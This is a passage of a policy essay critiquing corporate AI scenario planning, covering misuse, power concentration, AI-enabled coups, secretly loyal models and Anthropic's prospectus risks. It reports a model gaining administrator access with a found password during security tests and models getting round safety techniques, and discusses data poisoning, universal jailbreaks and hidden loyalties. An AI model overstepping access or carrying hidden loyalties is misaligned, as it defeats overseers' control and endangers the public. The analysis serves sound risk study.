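Corporate scenarios mostly treat misuse as something that happens to the reader's company. PwC sees a market for insurance against cyberattacks, BCG recommends cyber resilience as a way to win customers' trust, and Axios tells chief executives how to talk to staff and the public. The World Economic Forum lists AI-driven disinformation among the dangers of its scenario "The Age of Displacement", and pairs it with the opportunity for responsible use of AI to become a source of "trust, reputation and competitive differentiation".

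EY's "Constraint" scenario focuses the most on harm, but all of that harm comes from faulty AI. It leaves out fraudsters using AI that works perfectly. Deloitte advises companies to track error rates and output quality alongside speed, but these measures would also miss a fraudster's agent that made no errors.

A company that sells AI phone agents to dentists for booking appointments could also rent 500 lines to a customer who has the agents pose as a bank's security department. The victims would lose their savings, the bank would refund some of them, and the company would collect 500 subscriptions. Economists call these losses an *externality* because they fall on others and don't appear in the firm's accounts. If the company planned with any of the corporate scenario sets, it would consider its staff, its rivals and its own exposure to attack. Nothing in the scenarios would prompt it to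 ask who might rent its agents, how it would notice a fraud, or how fast it could cut the customer off.

BCG comes closest to asking this, since it recommends watermarking AI-made content so that other people can recognise it. Watermarking would help with fake videos but not with a phone call in progress.

The gap matters more for some companies than others. A bank that uses AI to sort its letters gives criminals very little help, so its planners can reasonably concentrate on defending the bank. A company that offers the public an AI agent also has to consider what its customers intend to do with it. The gap matters most for developers, whose models underlie thousands of other products and whose safeguards are imperfect. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, even in the best-defended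 systems.

### Control of a market and control of people

A company with a near-monopoly can raise its prices and offer worse terms, but a court can still fine it and a parliament can still break it up. Safety researchers worry about power so concentrated that those checks stop working, for example because the government depends on the company too heavily to enforce a judgment against it. Someone can also gain such power without dominating any market, as a president with a loyal army can.

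EY published two versions of its "Collapse" scenario. The version for business describes a market dominated by a single company, and EY's questions for executives are about how their own firms can stay competitive.

EY's version for governments, *Will government shape AI's future — or will AI shape government?*, is about power. In it, one platform or a small group of platforms controls models and infrastructure that public institutions can't do without, and officials have to restore "competition, resilience and democratic control". EY advises them to act early by requiring interoperable systems, funding public alternatives and including exit terms in their contracts. EY evidently understands the political danger, but it describes it only to the officials who have to deal with it. A company that sold AI to governments, or lobbied them about it, would learn nothing from the business version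 about its own part in "Collapse".

| Scenario | Who dominates | What they control | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, "Collapse", for business | One company | AI for all knowledge-based industries | Use several suppliers, protect data and staff |
| EY, "Collapse", for governments | One platform or a few | Systems on which public services run | Require portability, fund alternatives, plan exits |
| Deloitte, "The first-mover future" | The largest data-centre companies and early adopters | Models and market share | Governance, strategy, workforce planning, trust |
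| World Economic Forum, "The Age of Displacement" | A handful of "state-like" companies | The cost of automation, access to AI and its rules | Use several suppliers, engage regulators |

Deloitte mentions political stability once, when explaining why it matters who gains from AI agents. Its scenarios are about competition between firms and between workers. For "The first-mover future", it tells companies to watch for signs of trouble in the market or workplace: rising industry concentration, staff trusting their employer less, and good employees leaving.

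The Forum goes further and imagines dominant companies deciding who may use AI and how to govern it, which is normally a government's job. It warns that this distorts regulation. Yet the paper never describes a government trying to overrule these companies and failing, so readers can't tell whether democratic control has ended or only weakened. In the Forum's 2024 survey, about 24 percent of executives expected AI to make industries more concentrated, less than half the share that expected it to displace jobs.

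Concentration of power can lead to misuse. In "Silicon blackmail", a scenario ending by the Centre for Future Generations, five American companies quietly divide the world's AI market. When the European Union enforces its laws, the companies hint that they will leave, and within weeks they begin pausing operations. They have power over Europe without using force because European businesses have no replacement for their services.

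Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes another, longer-term route to concentrated power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The paper points out that capital and land are distributed much more unequally than income. If AI shrinks the share of income that goes to wages, most of the gains go to the owners of capital and land, and other people find it harder to regain influence through work. A company with a temporary lead could also buy up scarce minerals, power station sites and patents, or use its influence to shape regulation in its favour. Competition authorities would have to stop this before they lost the ability to do so.

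### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize a country. The paper starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers, police and officials can also desert a ruler they think is losing.

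AI could make human police and officials unnecessary to a ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a ruler who builds a police force of completely loyal drones and robots. Such a ruler could put down an uprising without worrying whether the police sympathised with the crowd. Automated officials could keep collecting taxes after human officials had walked out. An elected leader could also use loyal machines to stay in office after losing an election, which political scientists call a *self-coup*.

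A fully automated dictatorship by 2030 is hard to believe, because armies and ministries adopt technology slowly and machines need fuel, repairs and spare parts from people, including technicians who could strike. But a ruler would not have to replace everyone. In the attempted Soviet coup of 1991, a single unit's refusal mattered a great deal, so a small automated force could be enough to change the result.

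A better objection is that AI need not obey whoever gives the orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments require military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, and that they buy it from several suppliers so that no one company's systems make up most of the force. AI that followed these rules might be a stronger check on illegal orders than human soldiers, who have often obeyed them. This would depend on who wrote the rules and who could change them, which a government would have to settle before it handed military work to AI.

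### Loyalties that nobody can see

A second route is for someone inside an AI company to train a model that is secretly loyal to one person. The model would behave normally in tests and daily use until a chosen moment, when it would act for that person. If the company used the model to help build its successors, the model could pass its loyalty on to them. Customers, perhaps including an army, would install the systems themselves.

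Parts of this are technically plausible. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from, and their results suggested it may be easier than experts had believed. Planting lasting loyalty to a person would be much harder than planting a hidden reaction to a particular phrase, because the loyalty would have to guide the model through situations its designer never imagined. Developers can't get even the behaviour they openly want with that kind of reliability, as OpenAI learned in July.

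The scheme would also have to stay secret, and any engineer, security employee or outside tester who discovered it could expose it. This protection is strongest in a large company where people review each other's work, and it weakens as AI takes over the review. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties and companies to protect their training process from their own senior staff as well as from spies.

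Rival companies offer less protection here than in a market, where a bank that finds a fault in one model can switch to another. An army that doesn't know about a fault has no reason to switch. Rivals could help by testing each other's systems, but they have little commercial reason to allow it.

In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had other goals, the plotters would have made it very easy for them to take power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but many plotters in history have been reckless.

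### A lead that grows

The third route is automated research. If AI can do the work of a company's researchers, the company can run many thousands of copies and develop its next model sooner, and that model will be better at research. A few people who controlled that company, or the government agency overseeing it, might then have abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else could match.

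MacAskill and Moorhouse note that when growth speeds up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same path. Suppose a company's research capacity doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, then in one and a half, and a rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capacity | Rival's capacity | Leader's advantage |
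|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

If capacity had kept doubling every twelve months, the leader would have stayed 1.4 times ahead. If the leader ran short of chips or electricity and stopped improving, the rival would catch up in six months. So the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible during those months.

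Close competition is the main reason to doubt that anyone will get such a lead. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI compared only released models. Developers have stronger ones in-house, as the unreleased model in the July attack showed, and outsiders can't see how much stronger. METR's estimate that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead, because rivals may have sped up just as much.

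Another objection is that governments have armies and can raid a company's offices or cut off its electricity. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and a chief executive who tried to seize power would probably face much harsher measures early on. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company at the frontier could build its own army very quickly if AI set off explosive industrial growth. This is the least convincing of their routes, because the company would have to build and test the weapons without the authorities noticing or acting. But state power doesn't protect against plotters who already run the state, so a head of government working with one compliant AI company is a much more plausible threat than the company alone.

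### Why the remedies conflict

Letting everyone use powerful AI is the simplest way to stop a few people having sole use of it, but it also gives criminals access. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can block an account or fix a weakness.

The Centre for Future Generations works through the dilemma by setting the same limit on open models in several of its endings. The limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of basic calculations used in a training run.

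"Decentralised mayhem" is the ending of "Plateau" in which ransomware spreads. In it, governments in the United States, the European Union and China ban open publication of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but only after uncensored copies of a strong model are circulating.

In "Silicon blackmail" the United States restricts open models early. The president acts after a series of deepfakes made with such models, at the urging of executives from the big AI companies, and Europe is left with no alternative to those companies. In "The agent economy" the United States imposes much the same limit, but Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company has a competitive system by the time the limit begins. Customers there can leave an American supplier, so the threat to withdraw loses much of its force.

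The UK Government Office for Science's security scores for its scenarios show the same conflict. Security is weak in "Open Frontier", where AI is most widely available, and much better in "Transformation Economy", where two American firms lead. But it is worst in "Take-Off", where access is also narrow. Restricting AI to a few organisations makes misuse harder, but it does not make those organisations trustworthy.

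The restrictions may also not work for long. If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, a company's safeguards delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about half a year. AISI has studied two other restraints on biological AI. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data works and leaves useful abilities intact, but that further training by a user might undo it. The other restraint is *managed access*, which allows only approved researchers to use a tool. This protects very little if coding agents can rebuild published tools from limited information, so AISI tested whether they could.

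A six-month lead over attackers is still useful to defenders. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding weaknesses with the latest models. They can repair those weaknesses before attackers have models as good. But a hospital benefits only if someone installs the repairs, and small organisations often put this off.

Some measures avoid the conflict because they limit the damage from misuse without limiting who has AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stocks of advanced protective equipment and systems that track new pathogens, all of which would also help against natural epidemics. Davidson and colleagues propose a middle course between full openness and sole control. They would give several independent bodies, but not the whole public, access to the strongest systems, so that a government's rivals, courts and legislature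 are not left behind. That would limit concentration of power with much less risk of misuse than public access, although each added user is another place from which the model could leak.

Someone also has to decide who gets access. When OpenAI released a model this year to about 20 partners that the government had vetted, the restriction kept it from criminals but gave officials control over access. Surveillance raises the same difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI able to search vast amounts of data could find a group planning a biological attack or a coup, but could equally find a government's critics. Independent judges and published rules would make such a system safer, but a would-be dictator would remove them first.

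A company faces a smaller version of the problem when it buys AI. EY recommends several partners and open choices as protection against a dominant supplier, and no supplier can withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the company's own servers. But the company then has to watch for abuse itself, which the supplier would otherwise do. If it builds the model into a product, as the seller of phone agents might, no one else is likely to notice the customer with 500 lines.

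## The case for planning only for futures a company can act on

An executive can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still leave it out of the company's plans, because the company could do nothing about it. The consultancy BCG gives chief executives this advice in its 2026 article on why AI may stay jagged. This is the strongest argument for leaving severe risks out of corporate scenarios, because it would apply even if those risks were likely.

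### BCG's version of Pascal's wager

BCG reserves the term AGI for a virtuoso at every kind of mental work, and adds that such a system would quickly absorb what most organisations know, including things nobody has written down. BCG then reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows whether AI will stay jagged or become AGI.
2. If AGI arrives, no planning or investment will help a company. Knowledge work becomes obsolete, and even firms that make physical goods suffer, because many of their customers lose their jobs.
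3. If AI stays jagged, preparation pays. Every company will have access to the same models, so the winners will be those whose staff use them best.
4. A company cannot avoid choosing which future to prepare for.

BCG concludes that leaders should prepare, as far as they can, for AI that keeps improving but has limits. It compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager and says it fits in a simple table. The table below uses invented profit figures for one company, in millions of dollars.

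| | AI stays jagged | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare for jagged AI** | +10 | −100 |
| **Prepare for AGI** | +2 | −100 |

The executive doesn't need a forecast, because preparing for jagged AI is the better choice whatever the odds of AGI. If the chance of AGI is *p*, the advantage is 8 × (1 − *p*) million dollars, which is $7.2 million at a 10 percent chance and $0.8 million at a 90 percent chance.

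Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should live as believers, because they lose a little if God does not exist and gain eternal happiness if God does. The possible gain is large enough to decide the question even if God's existence is unlikely. BCG's extreme case, by contrast, does not affect the decision, because the company loses the same amount whatever it does.

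BCG's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that preparation for AGI is useless. If preparing limited the loss to $20 million instead of $100 million, it would be the better choice whenever the chance of AGI exceeded about 9 percent. Forecasts from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute implied roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, though for a less demanding definition of AGI than BCG's.

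BCG has a good reason not to follow Pascal's reasoning completely. If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, a planner has to plan around the worst disaster anyone can imagine. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. But a company can refuse to plan around one-in-a-billion disasters and still plan for ones with a chance of several percent.

### Problems with the argument

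BCG's conclusion depends mostly on its definition of AGI. If AI can do everything people can do with their minds and also has all of a company's knowledge, it follows almost automatically that the company has no advantage left to protect. But this conclusion applies only to that extreme. AI could do far less and still put many people out of work, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Adding such a future to the table changes the result.

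| | Jagged AI, mild disruption | Jagged AI, mass unemployment | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepare for mild disruption only** | +10 | −60 | −100 |
| **Prepare for both kinds of jagged AI** | +7 | −20 | −100 |

The broader preparation costs $3 million if disruption is mild and saves $40 million if it is severe. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of mass unemployment, assuming AI stays jagged, is more than about 7 percent. An executive can accept everything BCG claims about AGI and still have reason to prepare for a severe future, but needs a forecast to decide.

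Even under BCG's definition, some preparation would help a company's owners. For example, a law firm might choose between buying its office with a 25-year loan and renting one on three-year leases. If AGI made its lawyers' work worthless in year eight, the firm could leave a rented office when the current lease ended, but it would still owe 17 years of payments on a loan. Renting might cost more in the meantime, so the choice depends on how likely the firm thinks AGI is.

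Many dangers also don't require AGI. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, including reported breaches at two banks. A single hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's coding agent for help finding places to sell it. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter lists hospitals and water treatment plants as targets, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the AI that defenders would use, so they gain from alarm. But if the reports are right, the South Korean banks'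 losses came from AI that was already available to anyone.

Most preparation works partly, but BCG treats it as either working or not. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that companies can restrict which files, code and tools an AI system can reach, or require human approval before it takes certain actions. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers but caps it at 20 payments a night of up to $5,000 each. A hijacker who controlled the agent for one night could steal up to $100,000. Without the cap, the hijacker could empty an account holding $3 million. But customers want fewer limits, because an agent is more useful when it can read their email and browse the internet.

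The table also assumes that a company's choice has no effect on which future arrives. A smoker could use a similar table to justify smoking. With or without lung cancer, someone who enjoys cigarettes would rather have smoked, so smoking looks better in both columns. The mistake is ignoring that smoking makes cancer more likely.

BCG's assumption is nearly right for a retailer thinking about AGI, since no retailer can noticeably speed up or delay it. It is wrong for a retailer thinking about hijacked agents, because the chance of a hijacking depends on what the retailer lets its agents do. It is badly wrong for a developer, whose decisions about training and release affect both when AGI arrives and how safe it is.

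### Why a safeguard can be worth having but not worth buying

A company that can reduce a danger may still choose not to, because other people would bear most of the loss. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on extra testing before it releases a model, which would lower the chance that the model causes a $100 billion disaster from 1.0 percent to 0.9 percent. If the disaster happened, lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer $5 billion. Everyone else would bear the remaining $95 billion, which is the externality.

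| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected saving from a 0.1-point lower chance | $100 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the testing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result | Gain of $80 million | Loss of $15 million |

A developer that considered only its own profit would skip the testing, even though society would gain five times its cost. The developer would pay for the testing only if it expected to bear more than 20 percent of the loss.

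The mismatch grows with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose the developer is worth $10 billion and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. Society's expected saving rises a hundredfold, to $10 billion, but the developer's expected saving only doubles, to $10 million, so the testing would still not be worth its cost to the developer. A planner who counts only the company's own losses will therefore underestimate the harm from the worst disasters most.

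Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged careless developers more. But Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe caused by AI might be too large for any one insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole industry. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists this among the most striking warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public.

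### What the argument gets right

Most of BCG's readers run companies that buy AI, and one buyer has very little influence over how developers behave. A bank that pays $5 million a year to a developer with sales of $50 billion accounts for 0.01 percent of those sales. If the bank switched to another developer in protest at poor testing, the first developer would hardly notice, and the bank might end up with a worse tool.

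Clients also pay for advice they can use. In a BCG survey, 72 percent of chief executives said they were the main decision makers on AI, twice the share of a year earlier, and half thought their own jobs depended on AI paying off. An executive in that position with one afternoon for a strategy workshop will want to discuss products, staff and suppliers. A consultant who used the time to discuss engineered viruses might not be hired again.

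Economists would add that the developer who skips the testing is making the right financial decision for its shareholders. They would normally fix an externality with a public rule that either requires every developer to do the testing or makes developers pay for more of the harm. A rule also stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. On this view, consultants are right to leave catastrophes to governments.

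But companies influence which rules governments adopt by lobbying, joining trade associations and responding to consultations. A hospital group or a retailer has a strong interest in making developers test their models, since it could be a victim, and it can easily support a testing requirement. The reply also doesn't apply to dangers that a buyer can reduce on its own, such as hijacked agents. A scenario set for buyers should include these, even if it reasonably gives engineered viruses only a paragraph.

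### Developers plan for the day after

Developers can't use BCG's defence, because they can act on the severe risks. Some of their executives are planning for those risks in private. In October 2026, Curi reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause would be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

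The planners assume that Democrats would then move quickly to shut down AI. They also expect obstacles: a Congress that doesn't understand the technology, an economy that depends on building data centres, and open-weight models that nobody can recall. The companies know that Congress won't pass regulation now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster, so their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

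OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Most of the other details come from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how developed the plans are or whether the companies have others.

These are real scenario exercises, with a specific danger and a decision attached, but the decision is about politics. The catastrophe is the starting point, as an oil embargo might be for an airline, and the plan deals with what happens to the industry afterwards. A developer could also use the scenario to decide which model to delay, or how to help a hospital whose records an attack had wiped. Preparing members of Congress could still be useful to the public, since laws written in a panic are often bad, but it also gives the companies facing regulation an early say in the rules.

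The plans don't show that developers neglect prevention. Axios reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, adding stronger monitoring and security. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the attack had forced the company to pause its own model training, a costly step that it took itself.

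Competition limits how cautious a developer will be on its own. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Suppose that a month of extra testing costs a developer $20 million if its rivals wait too, but $500 million if they release their models and take its customers. Most of the extra $480 million goes to the rivals, so it is a loss to the careful developer but not to society. Each company might therefore refuse to delay on its own but accept a delay that applied to all of them.

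Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in late February 2026 the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The dilemma explains why developers want common rules. It is a weaker excuse for omitting safeguards that cost little and don't delay a release, such as checking what agents say to one another during a test.

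### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It devotes about 90 of roughly 300 pages to risks, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The section covers all the dangers that corporate scenarios tend to leave out or shrink:

- **Loss of control.** AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques. Four of them entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their tasks.
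- **Misuse.** ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that the company's most capable models could meaningfully help people who want to build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic describes its safeguards as incomplete and says that people have already got past them.
- **Concentration of power.** AI used on a large scale could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and destabilise international politics.

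Anthropic also says that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If the models misbehaved, they could undermine that research or weaken the training of future models. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is to have AI improve its successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic is therefore telling investors that its commercial success depends on a process that could cause it to lose control of its systems.

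The filing shows that business documents can discuss severe risks in plain terms. EY's readers would learn much more about loss of control from Anthropic's prospectus than from EY's four futures. Much of the difference is probably due to the law. Investors in the United States can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk. Nobody is likely to sue a consultancy for leaving an attack out of its free scenarios.

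For the same reason, the length of the list is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes each item. Mills calls the document unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thinks it understates the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of misaligned AI as ordinary engineering. Both descriptions fit, because the filing's extraordinary warnings are a small part of a long text that also covers computing contracts and a dispute with the Pentagon.

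Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus counts harm as something that could cost Anthropic money, and leaves out what Anthropic's products could cost everybody else. This is the criticism most relevant to the externality. In the example of the $100 billion disaster, the prospectus would cover the developer's $5 billion loss and little of the other $95 billion. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so judged by that purpose, this isn't an omission.

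Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a second document alongside its prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement" for the people its AI could harm. Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks. One concerns people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and another concerns a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. The proposed statement would have to name the people who supervise the AI and show that they have enough time and information to check its work, and the power to reverse its decisions. Publishing the statement would not in itself make Anthropic pay for any harm, but courts and regulators could use it as evidence to make the company pay.

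Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to act on the costs to others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a *public benefit corporation*, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors could cite that duty to justify approving the $20 million of testing, even though it would lose shareholders money. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The structure therefore doesn't guarantee that the company would adopt a costly safeguard.

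### Other reasons severe risks drop out

The argument that a company should plan only for futures it can act on explains some of the gaps, but not all. Besides executives' training, the format of the scenarios, the publishers' commercial interests and the strangeness of the subject may also contribute.

The two-by-two matrix makes safety easy to leave out, but it can't be the main reason companies do so. EY's futures have no stated axes, and none of them includes an attack. Nextcontinent used a matrix and still made human control one of its axes, because its consultants thought the question was important. The matrix reinforces a preference planners already have, because it leaves no room to add a question they first left out.

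Consultancies also have an interest in selling AI projects. BCG reported that companies planned to double their spending on AI in 2026, and that chief executives had committed more than 30 percent of that year's AI investment to agents. Sylvain Duranton, who co-wrote the report, leads BCG X, the division that designs and builds technology for clients. He said the advantage would go to chief executives who reshape whole functions of their companies. BCG offers playbooks for companies that want to transform themselves with AI, and makes videos with staff from OpenAI and Microsoft.

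We would expect a firm with these interests to discuss the risks it can sell a remedy for and pass over those that might put clients off AI. The corporate scenario sets partly fit this pattern. They cover governance, reliability and trust at length, which consultancies help clients with, but offer no measures against concentration of power. However, EY sells cybersecurity services and still left cyberattacks out of its futures, so some gaps must be simple oversights. These interests also don't always lead to hype. BCG told clients that AGI might need a new kind of AI altogether, whereas a consultancy that only wanted to frighten them into buying could have said that AGI was close.

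Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in a 2024 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing that few organisations were seriously planning for AI to keep improving, although they plan for recessions, elections and natural disasters. He blamed talk of superintelligence that will either save or doom everyone. In his view, most people find such predictions far-fetched or dismiss them as marketing, and those who believe them see no point in planning. He argued that when the choice is between planning for superintelligence and planning for nothing, organisations always plan for nothing.

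Mollick's remedy was to break the subject into four smaller futures that an organisation should plan for: AI that stops improving, AI that improves steadily, AI that improves exponentially, and AGI. Even the first would bring years of disruption, because firms had barely begun to use the AI they already had. BCG thanks Mollick for work that contributed to its article, but it tells chief executives to focus on a single scenario, whereas he had warned against picking one official future.

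The timing gives some support to Mollick's explanation. The Forum's January paper focused on jobs, whereas Axios and Snyder, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, opened with escaped agents. Writers for executives found a disaster much easier to discuss once it had a date, a victim and a lawsuit. If that is the main reason, corporate scenarios will tend to include each kind of catastrophe only after a small version of it has happened.

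## What managers are taught about AI risk

Executives' training may be another reason severe risks drop out of company plans. By 2019, about 55 percent of employees of listed American companies worked under a chief executive with a business degree, up from 35 percent in the early 1980s (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, 2025). Consultancies also recruit heavily from business schools. If these schools teach people to judge decisions mainly by what they do for shareholders, their graduates may give little thought to a danger that would fall mostly on others.

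### A version that evidence could refute

One testable claim is that business education changes which AI risks executives notice, consider their own responsibility, and spend money on. If so, two executives with the same job, pay, laws and competitors should make different decisions about these risks when only one went to business school.

A simple rule shows where education could enter the decision. An executive buys a safeguard if

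fall in the chance of harm × (the firm's loss + *w* × everyone else's loss) > cost of the safeguard

Here *w* is the weight the executive gives to other people's losses, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the firm's own). The developer is deciding whether to spend $20 million on testing that would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would bear only $5 billion of the loss. The executive refuses the testing if *w* is 0 but approves it once *w* is above about 0.16, which means counting each dollar that others would lose as about 16 cents.

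Education could change this calculation in two ways. An executive who has never heard of the danger sets the reduction in the chance of harm at zero and never considers *w*. One who has learned that managers owe a duty only to shareholders may know the danger well and still set *w* at 0. But several other things could lead to the same decision.

| Explanation | What it changes | What would support it |
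|---|---|---|
| Education | Which dangers the executive knows about, and *w* | Managers decide differently after a course that similar managers did not take |
| Selection | *w*, before the course starts | Business students already differ from other students on their first day |
| Pay | The executive's private reward for going ahead | The same manager decides differently under a different bonus |
| Law | The firm's share of the loss | Managers of every background change their decisions after a new rule |
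| Competition | The cost of the safeguard | Managers accept a delay once their rivals must accept it too |

Competition can prevent education from changing an executive's decision. If waiting a month for the tests would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers, even an executive who counts victims' losses as fully as the firm's (*w* = 1) would refuse to wait, because the expected saving to the firm and victims together is only $100 million. Education is therefore more likely to affect decisions about safeguards that are cheap and don't delay a release.

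### Business degrees and workers' pay

The best evidence that managers' education affects their conduct concerns wages. Acemoglu and colleagues build on a study of management styles by Bertrand and Schoar (2003), which compared the same large American companies under different chief executives. Return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns) was more than one percentage point higher under chief executives with an MBA. Their investment decisions were also closer to what finance textbooks recommend, responding more to growth prospects than to the cash the company had. The comparison could not show that the degree caused these differences, because people who already thought this way may be more likely to choose an MBA.

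Acemoglu and colleagues also asked who gained. They tracked what happened when a "business manager", their term for a chief executive with any business school degree, took over from a chief executive without such a degree. Their data cover about 9,900 listed companies in the United States and private-sector firms in Denmark. The changes below are relative to firms without business managers, and those for pay and the labour share are over five years.

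| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | −6% | −3% |
| Labour's share of the firm's income | −5 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 percentage points | +1.5 percentage points |
| Output, investment and employment | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |

Suppose a company adds $100 million of value a year and pays $60 million of it to its staff. If labour's share falls by five percentage points, $5 million a year moves from the staff to the owners. Output doesn't rise, so the higher profit comes largely from lower labour costs. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the spread of business managers explains about a fifth of the fall in labour's share of income in the United States since the early 1980s.

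A company might appoint a business manager because it already plans to cut costs, in which case the manager's degree wouldn't be the cause of the cuts. The researchers give three reasons to doubt this explanation. Wages at these companies followed the same path as elsewhere until the appointment. The results were similar when the old chief executive had retired or died, which is less likely to be part of a plan. Companies with more MBA holders on the board were much more likely to replace a retiring chief executive with a business manager, and estimates based on that difference gave similar effects.

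A weakness of the evidence from boards is that directors with MBAs might press any chief executive to hold down wages. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that most boards take little part in running a company day to day, and that trends before the retirements were similar whatever the board's make-up. Even if the directors did cause the change, their own business education could still be responsible.

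The clearest evidence of how the managers differ comes from Danish exporters. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control, firms without business managers shared the gain with workers, raising wages by about 1.7 percent for a 10 percent rise in value added per worker. Firms with business managers didn't raise wages at all. When foreign demand fell, both groups behaved alike, probably because nominal pay is hard to cut.

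Selection is harder to rule out. An earlier version of the paper, *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2022), tested it using the high school records of Danish managers. Pupils tend to follow the degree choices of pupils a year ahead who have similar grades. When 10 percent more of those older pupils chose business degrees, a pupil became 1 to 3 percent more likely to choose one too. Some managers therefore studied business partly because of who happened to be in the year above, which has little to do with how they felt about sharing profits. Using only this variation, the researchers found that education explained most of the effect on wages and selection explained little.

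This is a clever test of a difficult question, but the push from older pupils was weak and the test covers one small country. The 2025 version leaves selection to a separate paper. Both versions report that Danish managers with only an economics degree had no similar effect on wages, so learning economics alone doesn't seem to produce the effect.

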